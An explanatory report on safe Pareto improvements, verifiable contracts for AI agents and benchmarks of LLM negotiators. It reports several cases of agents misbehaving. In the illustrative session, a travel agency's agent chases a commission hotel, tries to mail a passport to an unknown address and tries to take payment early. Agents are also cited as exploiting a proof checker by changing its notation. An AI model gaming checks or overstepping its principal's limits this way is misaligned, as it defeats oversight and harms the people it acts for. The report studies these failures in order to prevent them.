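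| Choices | Original game, with armies | Values given to the representatives | Real result without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | 2, 2 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Both refrain | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The representatives face the same values in both games, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now make competing demands without armies, which does no harm. If one would have given way, it still does. This link between the results of two games is an outcome correspondence, and it rests on two assumptions:

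- Removing strictly dominated actions doesn't change how the representatives play.
- When two games have no dominated actions and the same structure, the representatives play them the same way. Two games have the same structure if one can match their actions so that each player's values in one are a positive multiple of its values in the other, plus a constant.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a change of game is a safe Pareto improvement exactly when some outcome correspondence leaves nobody worse off, a condition that doesn't require probabilities.

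The assumptions can fail. People often use names and context to coordinate, so a representative might choose differently when "army" becomes "no army". The first assumption also usually requires that the representatives can't make further commitments. The guarantee compares each result only with what would have happened in the original game, so if Aliceland would have given way and received 0, it still receives 0, even if it had 1 before the dispute began.

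Sometimes one party can make the improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one player's robot has an incentive to steal a shared resource, so the other player's robot guards it, and the players get 1 and 2. If the first player commits its robot not to steal, the second no longer needs to guard it, and both get 4. If the robots must also agree on a project, the commitment could shift that choice in one player's favour. The first player then has to adjust its robot's values so that the choice of project keeps its original structure. A player with the power to commit might prefer to take the whole gain, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the other side may retaliate against commitments that leave it worse off.

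### Why would confident parties agree?

A party with expectations about how the other side will act may reject an improvement. For example, a principal that expects the other side to back down sees little need to make conflict less harmful, and may fear that agreeing will weaken its bargaining position.

DiGiovanni and colleagues consider principals who maximise expected utility and submit programs that can read each other's code. Each program contains a default strategy and a rule for renegotiating bad results. If both programs can renegotiate, they compute the result of their defaults. They carry out an improvement if both rules propose it, and otherwise follow their defaults. In the meeting example, two assistants that would have insisted on different slots could both move to slot 3, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0.

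They prove that each principal will prefer a program that can renegotiate if the principal is certain that the other side won't punish it for using one, and if it breaks ties in expected utility in favor of such programs. Under similar assumptions, each principal is willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for both principals.

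The guarantee can be worth very little in a negotiation over price. If the supplier's cost is $460 and the company gains at any price below $520, every price in between is efficient. The worst efficient price is $520 for the company and $460 for the supplier, so each is guaranteed a payoff of zero, the same as walking away. The method helps most when a failed negotiation would leave the parties worse off than if they had never begun.

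Making conflict less harmful may also encourage agents to demand more. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* compares this with moral hazard, in which people take more risks because they are protected from the consequences. An agent that would otherwise have asked for 50% of a resource might ask for 60%. The other side can respond by participating only if that doesn't change the agent's demands, but it then needs a way to verify what the agent would have demanded otherwise.

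The agenda also describes a way to make threats less harmful. A principal gives its agent a surrogate goal, a new goal that the agent cares about slightly more than the original one. A counterparty that wants to make a threat will then target the surrogate goal, and carrying out the threat won't harm the principal's real interests. The agent should concede no more than before, because otherwise the counterparty would gain from the change.

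### Commitments that others can verify

The instructions in the desert example work only if each side can confirm that the other's representative treats harmless demands as war. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) proposes commitments that outsiders can verify afterwards from what the parties did. In its example, two countries dispute a seaway. Once dominated actions are removed, each country chooses between making a diplomatic announcement and sending its navy.

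The countries first agree which lottery over real actions will follow each pair of choices. Before acting, they write their choices on paper and reveal them together.

| Choices on paper | Original payoffs | Expected payoffs from the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

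Each expected payoff is 0.6 times the original plus 2, so the paper game has the same structure as the original. Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the last row, but the formula requires −4, which is the expected payoff from an even chance of joint announcements or war. Nobody has to trust a representative's hidden values, because the countries can use a public source of randomness and observe whether both sides carry out the result.

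However, the improvement is in expected payoffs, which does not guarantee that a principal will be no worse off after the fact. If only the first country writes "navy", it has a two-thirds chance of 8 and a one-third chance of −1, instead of the certain 5 it would have received in the original game. If both write "navy", there is still an even chance of war.

### How often do such improvements exist?

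In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tested several methods on random two-player games. They generated 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player, with every payoff drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

| Method | Games with an improvement |
|---|---|
| New values for the representatives | 6.4% |
| Agreement on one fixed result or lottery | 7.5% |
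| Paper game | 9.0% |
| Paper game, with the option to destroy some of one's own payoff | 10.6% |
| New values for the representatives, with payments | 12.1% |
| Paper game, with payments between the players | 46.3% |

Payments make the largest difference, which is encouraging because most contracts involve them. But in 33% of all games, a paper game with payments could benefit only one of the two players. In one example, a collision costs the first player 6 instead of 9 but still costs the second player 9. The agreement is safe for both, but the second player gains nothing from it and so has no reason of its own to sign. Payments also made it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use. Random payoffs may not resemble those of real contracts, so the percentages are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often a company could use one.

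The players can sometimes gain more by selling a bet on their own game. In a version of the collision example, they promise to pay an outsider 24 if both choose the aggressive action. They can afford this because they would then carry out a better result instead of colliding. An outsider who thinks each player has a one in six chance of being aggressive would value the promise at 24/36, or about 0.67. The players split the price and gain whatever happens. The outsider may lose, and the scheme fails if the sale changes how the players choose.

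### What the agent must know about preferences

These methods don't require predictions about play, but they still require some knowledge of preferences. The desert example requires the least. The parliaments can copy into the new instructions whatever values their representatives would otherwise have used, so a mistake in those values affects both games equally. Each parliament only has to know that every new result is at least as good for its country as the one it replaces. An agent with partial knowledge can check that this holds under every utility function compatible with what it knows. This is derived from the definitions and is not a published theorem.

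The paper game requires much more, because its payoffs are the countries' real expected utilities. Suppose the best result in the seaway dispute is worth 9 to the first country instead of 8. The lotteries then turn its original payoffs of 5, 2, 0 and −10 into about 5.7, 3.6, 2.3 and −4. Each is still an improvement, but you can no longer get all four by multiplying the original payoffs by one number and adding another, so the two games no longer have the same structure. The countries might then fight in the paper game when they would have settled the original dispute, leaving the first country with −4 instead of 2. With payments, the parties must also know what money is worth to each of them. Renegotiation programs assume that everyone knows the payoffs of the original game.

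In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider a principal who chooses which game a group of agents will play and whose preferences may be incomplete. One game is a safe improvement on another if its result is at least as good for the principal in every case that the assumed outcome correspondences allow. This becomes a test for partly known preferences if the principal ranks one outcome as at least as good as another only when every utility function compatible with what is known agrees. The agents' own payoffs still matter, because they determine which games have the same structure.

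In general, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But under common assumptions, such as the two used in the desert example, an agent can find the answer efficiently by combining correspondences. If the first game corresponds to a second, and the second to a third, the first corresponds to the third.

### Contracts that transfer rewards

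A more direct approach is to use payments to change what the parties want to do. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies this to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to collect rewards. One agent proposes a contract that moves rewards between agents depending on what happens, and any agent can veto it.

Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that cooperate get −1 each, and two that defect get −2 each. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Without a contract, each agent does better by defecting, so both defect and get −2. Under the proposed contract, a defector pays the other agent 1.5. A lone defector and the cooperator then both get −1.5, and each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

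If mutual defection is what would have happened without this contract, signing is safe whatever either agent does, because no result under the contract is worse than −2. But mutual defection is a prediction. An agent that could have defected against a cooperator would have received 0 without the contract, and it gets at most −1 under it.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts, they will maximise their total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, where each agent's plan remains its best at every stage. The theorem assumes that the agents know the rewards and can observe the state of the game. The agent that proposes the contract gets the whole gain, and the others are exactly as well off as if they had refused. In the supplier example, a supplier that knew a day's delay cost the company $20 would ask for $520. If the supplier believed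 this but the delay actually cost $60, the company would refuse and the gain would be lost.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight agents in five kinds of game. In one, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and an agent can offer to pay others for cleaning. In complex games like this one, agents trained with the paper's method came close to or exceeded the total reward of a single controller directing everyone. However, the total reward can rise even when one agent ends up worse off, and agents that are still learning may accept contracts that a perfectly rational agent would veto.

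## Will the contract be carried out as it was checked?

A check made before signing is reliable only if the parties do what they promised, or pay enough compensation if they don't. The supplier contract at $475 with delivery in 3 days passes at every delay cost *d* from $10 to $60. But if the company pays in advance and the parts arrive late or never, whether it ends up worse off depends on the compensation.

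| What happens | Change from signing | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The parts arrive on day 3 | 65 − *d* | +$5 to +$55 |
| They arrive on day 6, with no compensation | 65 − 4*d* | −$175 to +$25 |
| They arrive on day 6, with $60 for each late day | 245 − 4*d* | +$5 to +$205 |
| They never arrive, and the supplier refunds $475 on day 3 | −3*d* | −$180 to −$30 |

In the last row, the company reorders from its old supplier on day 3 and gets the parts on day 5, three days later than if it had never signed. To be sure of ending no worse off, it would therefore need a full refund plus $180 to cover the three-day delay at the highest possible cost of $60 a day.

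The supplier can also break a promise of compensation. Desai and colleagues assume that breaking a promise leaves the debtor worse off than keeping it, but a penalty won't deter a supplier that is about to close and has no money to pay it. One remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the agreed conditions are met. The company no longer depends on the supplier's willingness to pay, but someone still has to decide whether the supplier has performed.

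### A proof for every action

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose preventing breaches instead of compensating for them. They point out that the law generally doesn't treat an AI agent as a person who must answer for a breach, that legal duties alone would not give it a reason to comply, and that money can't undo every harm.

In their design, the agent that does the work runs inside the Airlock, a sealed environment whose software both parties can inspect. It can affect the outside world only through a fixed list of tools, such as one that books a hotel. The contract consists of clauses that must hold at every instant, a goal that triggers payment, and rules for ending the contract if the agent doesn't reach the goal. Each action then goes through four steps:

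1. The Airlock shows the agent the part of the current state that it may see.
2. The agent chooses an action and supplies a proof that the action keeps the clauses.
3. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof has to establish, and a small program checks the proof line by line.
4. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message.

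The proof must show that, from every state that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see, the action could lead only to states that also satisfy the clauses, according to a model of the tool. This has the same form as the test over every compatible utility function, since both cover every case that the available information leaves open. The proof must also show that the model allows at least one result. Otherwise, an action that the model didn't cover would pass automatically, just as every contract passes when an agent's knowledge contradicts itself.

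Proofs can be hard to find but are easy to check, so the design leaves finding them to the agent or to a separate proving program. The Airlock has to write the statement to be proved itself, because an agent could otherwise prove a different one. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, agents have already exploited another proof-checking system by changing its notation.

### The travel contract

The paper's main example is a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa.

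| Part of the contract | Term |
|---|---|
| Budget clause | Commitments, including fees, never exceed 2,000 euros |
| Hotel clause | Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| Passport clause | The passport goes only to the designated consulate |
| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Escrow | The agency receives a separate 300 euros once its agent proves the goal |
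| Other endings | The family gets the 300 euros back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

In an illustrative session, the agency's agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then books a night at the Hotel Aurora, which has a rating of 8, for 900 euros.

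Next, the agent receives an email, supposedly from the visa office, requesting that the passport be sent to an unknown address. The agent tries to send it, but the Airlock blocks the attempt because the recipient is not on the approved list. The agent also tries to collect its payment before the consulate has granted the visa, and fails. Once the visa and all three bookings are in place, the 300 euros go to the agency without further approval from the family, so the family can't withhold payment for completed work. The Airlock only checks whether each action complies with the clauses, so it detects neither the commission nor the fraudulent email.

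A simpler system could enforce the 2,000-euro budget with a fixed rule, such as a limit of 600 euros per night. Three nights would then cost at most 1,800 euros, but the rule would forbid a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which also fits the budget. With proofs, the agent can divide the money as it likes. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe rule based on the same information and models could permit more actions than theirs.

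The budget clause also depends on when the system records a payment. If it counted only receipts, the agent could send three payment instructions for 900 euros each before the first receipt arrived. The Airlock therefore records the maximum amount of each instruction before sending it. Actual charges then stay within the recorded total, provided the payment company never charges more than an instruction allows. This also covers charges that arrive after the contract has ended.

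### What the guarantees depend on

The commitment guarantee is that the clauses hold at every instant from the contract's start to its close, including during actions, whatever the agent requests. The proof is by induction. The contract starts only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and each action that starts in such a state passes only through such states. Between actions, the Airlock runs its own routine, which can end the contract before a clause fails, for example when the deadline is near.

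The completion guarantee covers how a contract ends. A contract may never start, because its conditions are not met. If it starts, it can end with payment after the agent has proved the goal, or with the agreed termination procedure, such as a refund. If the contract has a deadline, one of these two procedures must begin by then. Nothing guarantees that the agent will find a proof for each step or that the family will get its trip.

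Ciliberto and colleagues have also written the definitions and proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a program can check every step of a mathematical argument. This makes an error in the reasoning much less likely, but it can't show that the seven assumptions hold. None of those assumptions is about the agent's honesty.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
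| The models cover everything the tools can do | The booking tool can record a fee that its model leaves out |
| The Airlock's own routine starts the contract correctly and keeps the clauses | It waits too long before closing a contract near its deadline |
| The Airlock runs as specified | Someone changes the amount of a payment after the proof has passed |
| The records match the world | The payment company charges 950 euros on an instruction limited to 900 |
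| The clauses give the protection the parties want | The three hotels are in three different cities |
| The agent has no other way to act | It knows the family's card number and pays a hotel directly |

To confirm that the Airlock is running the agreed software, the parties use remote attestation, in which a processor signs a statement identifying the program it is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a related system that lets an agent's developer prove that a particular open-source safety filter ran before the agent responded. Remote attestation doesn't show that the program's rules are good.

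So far the case for the design is mathematical. Ciliberto and colleagues leave open whether people can write such contracts correctly and whether agents can find the proofs in time and without using too many resources. The theorems cover only one agent acting under one contract.

### Keeping every clause and still losing money

Suppose the agency's agent books three nights for 1,900 euros with no right to cancel, and the consulate then refuses the visa. The Airlock returns the 300 euros in escrow, and nobody has broken a clause, but the family has spent 1,900 euros on rooms it can't use. Even a successful trip could leave the family worse off. If the trip costs 2,300 euros including the agency's fee, as it may, and is worth only 2,100 euros to the family, the family loses 200 euros.

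The agency's agent also has no reason to spend less than the budget. It could book the Aurora for 900 euros even if an equally good hotel charged 300. Ciliberto and colleagues say that enforcement can't fix an agreement with the wrong terms. Their example is a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. They suggest that an AI system could help draft the clauses and search for results that satisfy them but that the parties wouldn't want.

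The principal ends up no worse off if the check before signing covers every outcome the clauses permit and finds the contract guaranteed safe, and the Airlock then keeps the parties within those clauses. This report derives that conclusion by combining the two parts. It is not a theorem in the paper, and it depends on all the assumptions behind both the check and the Airlock.

Since a contract can end early, its clauses should also make it safe to stop at any moment. Ciliberto and colleagues use such a clause for an agent that runs computing jobs on a budget. The bill so far, plus the most the jobs could add while shutting down, must stay within the budget. If the budget is $1,000, and the jobs cost $20 a minute and take five minutes to stop, the bill may not exceed $900 while they are running.

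The family could similarly forbid any booking made before it has the visa unless it can cancel that booking for free. In the supplier contract, the company could put its $475 in escrow and the supplier could add a deposit of $180. If the parts haven't arrived by day 3, the company gets both sums and reorders. It then ends up $0 to $150 better off than if it had never signed. The supplier would need to be confident of delivering on time, and may want a higher price for tying up its money.

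### A model's verdict in place of the principal's

No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family. For questions like this, the parties appoint an "expert" when they sign, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt. In the travel contract, the expert rates hotels from photos and reviews, and both parties accept its ratings as final.

The clause therefore guarantees a rating of at least 7, but not that the family will like the hotel. If the family needs a step-free entrance and the prompt doesn't mention one, a hotel with steps at the entrance can get an 8. This is another omitted attribute, this time missing from the expert's instructions. If the parties expect the expert to be wrong by at most one point, they can raise the threshold to 8, but this doesn't help with a need the expert never considers.

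A hotel can also write its description to get a higher rating from the model. Recording the verdict stops the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets a better answer, but only for the same hotel and the same evidence. Suppose new photos allow a new rating, and each set gives an unsuitable hotel a 10% chance of a 7. If the chances are independent, ten sets give it a 65% chance of passing. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the expert on borderline and deliberately misleading cases, specifying which evidence it receives, and stating when new evidence justifies another look. For an expensive booking, the family could also name itself as the expert, though it would then have to do the rating.

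### Arrangements that verify less

Other proposals check only part of what can go wrong between signing and payment.

| Arrangement | What it verifies | What can still go wrong for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate | The company authorised a purchase within limits | The parts never arrive |
| Linked records | Terms, authority and reserved funds belong to the same offer | The supplier refuses to perform |
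| Resource limits | An agent stays within its budget and time | It buys the wrong parts cheaply |
| Behavioural rules | An agent keeps its rules with a stated probability | It breaks a rule in the remaining cases |
| Verification before payment | Good enough evidence supports the payment | The evidence is false |

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties purchases to the user's permission through mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised an agent to do. A company could use a mandate to back up its safety check by setting a limit of $480, the highest price that passes the check for delivery in 3 days. Even a tricked agent could then not pay more. But the mandate also has to limit delivery time, because the company could lose $120 if it paid $480 for delivery in 5 days.

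Permission to buy also doesn't show that the agent accepted the terms that passed the check. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) gives the example of an airline that books hotel rooms for stranded passengers. If a hotel revises its offer after the airline has checked it, the airline's acceptance may apply to terms that nobody has examined. The paper's system, Talea, would therefore have each acceptance cite the exact version of the offer, using an identifier computed from the offer's content.

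Talea also separates three facts that are easily confused in a conversation between agents: what the parties agreed, whether each agent had the authority to agree to it, and whether the money and rooms are still available. A signature proves which account sent a message, but not that the account's owner may bind the organisation. Each organisation therefore records which actions its agent may take, with whom, up to what amount and for how long. An agent that passes this authority on can only narrow it. Likewise, if the supplier's agent in the supplier contract had no authority to sell below $490, the supplier may dispute that it is bound by a price of $475.

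Before accepting an offer, the airline reserves the most that offer could cost. Suppose its budget is $50,000, of which it has spent $20,000 and reserved $15,000 for offers it has accepted but hotels have not yet confirmed. It can then accept another offer only if that offer could cost no more than the remaining $15,000. The system must check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, or two agents could spend the same funds. A confirmation may still be on its way when the hotel's deadline passes, so the airline keeps the money reserved until it receives proof that the hotel has closed the offer.

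Eberhardt and Habiba have proposed these commercial controls but have not yet built them. They acknowledge that an organisation running its own controls can still sign false statements or refuse to perform.

Spending limits can also apply to the agent's own running costs. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two AI agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The contracts it proposes limit money, computing and time, and an agent that delegates work can't hand out more than its own budget. These limits are less strict than the reservations in Talea, because the cost of a step may be known only afterwards. An agent with $0.10 left can start a step that costs $0.50 and overspend before the system stops it.

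*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) aims for a high probability of compliance instead of certainty. Its contracts specify what must hold before an agent starts, what must stay true while it works, which actions it may take, and how it should recover from a lapse. In 1,980 sessions with seven language models, compliance with the strict rules ranged from 88% to 100%, and successful recovery from 17% to 100%. These rates can't support a guarantee, but they could support a contract that is safe on average. Suppose the new supplier delivers on day 6, without compensation, whenever it misses day 3. At a price of $475, the supplier must then be on time at least 97.2% of the time for the company to be no worse off on average at every possible delay cost.

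None of these methods shows that the parts in the box are the right ones. In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) argue that payment systems rely on someone else having decided whether the work was done. Escrow has the same gap, since it releases money when a condition is met but needs another source to confirm that. The agent may also have ordered the wrong thing, and then an honest merchant can deliver the order exactly and still leave the user worse off.

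Under RAILS, the parties first sign a description of the task, the acceptance criteria and the minimum quality of evidence. Several independent verifiers then examine the records, and each declares which evidence it relied on. No significant payment may be made on evidence below the agreed minimum. For example, the company could require a receipt from the carrier and a test of the parts, so the supplier's own report would not be enough to release the money.

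The rule controls the type of evidence but not its truth, so a forged receipt of the right type could still release the payment. RAILS partly allows for this by keeping a decision provisional until any conflicts are settled and the time for appeals has passed. The company has to choose that period with care, because a two-week appeal period ends too soon if a fault appears only after a month of use.

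## How well do current AI agents judge deals for their principals?

An agent that always judged deals correctly would need no check before signing. Researchers have begun to measure how far language models fall short of this. They have the models negotiate, then compare the results with what each side wanted. In most of these experiments, the researchers give the agents invented preferences, but in Project Deal, Anthropic had its agents find out what real people wanted.

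### A market for real belongings

In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each interview took less than ten minutes, and the answers became the agents' instructions. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals counted, more than 500 items were on offer, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

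Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in the real market and one copy. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

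These differences matter because the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions.

Participants hardly seemed to notice which model they had. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku. This is weak evidence either way, since a standard test would have detected a difference only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus. Still, a principal's satisfaction is a poor measure of how well the agent bargained.

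These comparisons also don't show whether the deals were safe. If the bicycle's owner would have accepted $30, both sales were beneficial. If the owner would rather have kept it than sold it for less than $50, Haiku's sale was unsafe. Sellers had stated their minimum prices, so a program could have checked each sale price against the seller's minimum.

Purchases are harder to check, because an item's value can depend on things a short interview doesn't cover. One participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The second snowboard is presumably worth much less to him than the first, though Anthropic found it uncanny how accurately Claude had modelled his taste. What he already owned was an omitted attribute, and a check on price alone would have passed the purchase.

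The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues. Anthropic doesn't recommend deploying agents this way in the real world. An agent's mistakes would probably harm its principal more in a market with professional sellers.

### When the agent knows what a deal is worth

If researchers assign the preferences, they can calculate whether each deal was safe. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 supply contract negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller makes each unit for $30 and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. The two sides must agree on a quantity and a total payment, or both get nothing. Each agent's instructions include the formula for its profit and tell it to reject any contract with a negative profit. The agent therefore fully knows its principal's preferences, but no outside program checks its decisions.

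The next table shows how often a contract gave one side an expected loss when each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

| Models | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|
| Flagship: GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier: GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 0.6% |
| Baseline: Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.9% |
| Baseline: Qwen2.5-14B | 20.0% |
| Baseline: GPT-4o-mini | 36.2% |

The two worst models are the only ones that don't work through a problem before they answer. In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. The buyer's calculation is the harder one. Suppose units sell for $60 each and demand is normally distributed with an average of 40 units and a standard deviation of 10. A buyer who orders 40 units will sell about 36 on average, because demand falls short about half the time, so its expected revenue is about $2,160. A model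 that multiplies 40 by $60 gets $2,400. It might then agree to pay $2,300 and lose about $140 on average.

The flagship models' 0.0% rate comes from 720 negotiations, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. In negotiations between flagship models from different providers, three of the 1,440 contracts lost money for one side, and Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three.

A model that avoids losses may still gain very little for its principal. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the seller kept only about 9% of the joint gain. When both models came from the same provider, the stronger one did better, as in Project Deal. GPT-5.2 kept 65% of the gain when selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept only 48% when selling to GPT-5.2. When the models came from different providers, general capability poorly predicted which one would get the larger share.

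When two language models negotiate, a good result may reflect a skilled agent or a weak opponent. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models against a simulated counterparty that follows known rules. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, 13 models each went through the same 1,800 negotiations over a single price. Each agent knew its own limit price exactly but had to guess the counterparty's.

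In two thirds of the negotiations, some price would have benefited both sides. Every model except GPT-4o-mini reached agreement in more than 93% of these, but the models differed widely in how much of the available gain they secured. In the table, a failed negotiation counts as a gain of zero.

| Agent | Agreements | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
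| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| Fixed rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance to the limit | 99.9% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% |

Suppose the new supplier would sell for as little as $460 and the company would pay up to $520. The company would pay about $478 if it got 69% of the gain, and about $489 if it got 52%. Both contracts are beneficial, so a safety check would pass either one.

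In the remaining third, no price suited both sides, so any agreement would have broken the agent's own limit. Twelve of the models never agreed to a deal in these 600 negotiations, and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed to one. This result makes the models look slightly more reliable than they were. Across all 1,800 negotiations, Qwen3.6-Plus, Grok 4.20 and GLM-5.1 each broke a hard rule, such as their own price limit, in 1.3% to 2.1% of cases. An offer beyond the agent's limit does no harm if it falls short of what the counterparty needs, but a less demanding counterparty would accept it.

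### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) tested whether agents can use information about the other side. They had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery time, colour and warranty. They assigned each agent a utility function with random weights. In some conditions, an agent also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations. Scores run from 0, the point where an agent should walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

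| Who receives the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse, by 0.044. The seller's drop could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude only that the list didn't help the seller.

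The agents understood the information. Halfway through a negotiation, more than 70% of what informed buyers wrote about the seller's priorities was correct. But sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting anything in return. When the two sides wanted different options, such as for the car's model or interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, and the seller didn't get a higher price for giving way. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name something they wanted in return for each concession. This did not make the agreements more efficient, and informed agents more often failed to reach a deal.

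The final price also depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Questioning the principal more thoroughly may therefore not lead to better deals, because an agent that learns its principal's preferences exactly may still sign much the same contract.

The experiment can't show whether agents sign unsafe contracts, because it sets each side's walk-away point at the worst contract within its permitted range, and almost any deal is better than that. If the seller had another offer worth 0.42, its average deal without the list would be better than that offer, but its average deal with the list would be worse.

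A larger and more recent study, *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the value of such information depends on the task and the model. It tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in three kinds of market. Every agent knew its own values exactly. Depending on the condition, it knew nothing specific about the others, had a hint such as a ranking, or knew their exact values.

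When the seller made the only offer in bargaining over a single price, telling the seller the buyer's exact value raised the seller's average gain for all ten models. The car negotiation may have been harder because it had ten terms, or the older model may have been less able to use the information it had.

More information could also reduce the total gain. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, replacing rankings with exact values led agents to demand better prices, so some pairs didn't trade even though both sides could have gained. For Claude Opus 5.5, the total gain fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum. When two agents exchanged goods, exact values lowered the total for GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% to 90.8% but raised it for Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6%. A company would have to test the models involved to know whether disclosure will help.

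### A check that blocks losing deals

In the single-price bargaining, Erdogan and colleagues also used a safeguard to stop agents from accepting offers that would lose them money. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 negotiated 90 times at each level of information, and the safeguard blocked 13 attempts to accept such an offer.

| What the agents knew about each other | Losing deals blocked |
|---|---|
| Only that costs and values lie between 20 and 100 | 8 of 90 |
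| That some price would benefit both | 5 of 90 |
| The exact cost and value | 0 of 90 |

Erdogan and colleagues give these counts only for Sonnet, so they don't show how often other models needed the safeguard.

In one of the blocked deals, an item cost the seller $35 and was worth $41.40 to the buyer. The seller asked for $70 and then $55, and the buyer accepted $55, which would have lost it $13.60. In its private explanation, the buyer calculated the loss and concluded that it should reject the offer. The same contradiction appeared in 11 of the 13 cases. In the other two, the agent wrongly described the offer as profitable.

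The answer format may have contributed to these mistakes. Models had to give their decision before their reasoning, so they could commit to accepting a deal before doing the calculation. They also ran at a low reasoning setting. Asking for the calculation first might prevent some errors, though the study did not test this.

Erdogan and colleagues don't explain how the safeguard works. It presumably recognises a loss by comparing the price with the exact cost or value that the researchers assigned. The agent already had that number, so the safeguard corrected failures to act on known preferences and didn't have to deal with unknown ones.

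The study also did not include a comparison run without the safeguard. In the example above, the buyer would have lost $13.60 and the seller would have gained $20. Liang and Xu deliberately left out such safeguards, so their results are the best indication of what happens more generally. The share of loss-making contracts ranged from zero to more than a third, depending on the model, but they used different models and a different task.

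By blocking the deal, the safeguard left both sides with nothing, although any price between $35 and $41.40 would have benefited both. It could do better by returning the decision to the agent with an error message and letting the negotiation continue.

A check on acceptances also doesn't catch good deals that an agent refuses. In another negotiation, Sonnet was selling an item that cost $22.40. It told the buyer that $25 was below its cost, although it had calculated a profit of $2.60 in its private explanation. It then turned down a final offer of $26. The refusal was safe, but the seller missed a gain of $3.60.

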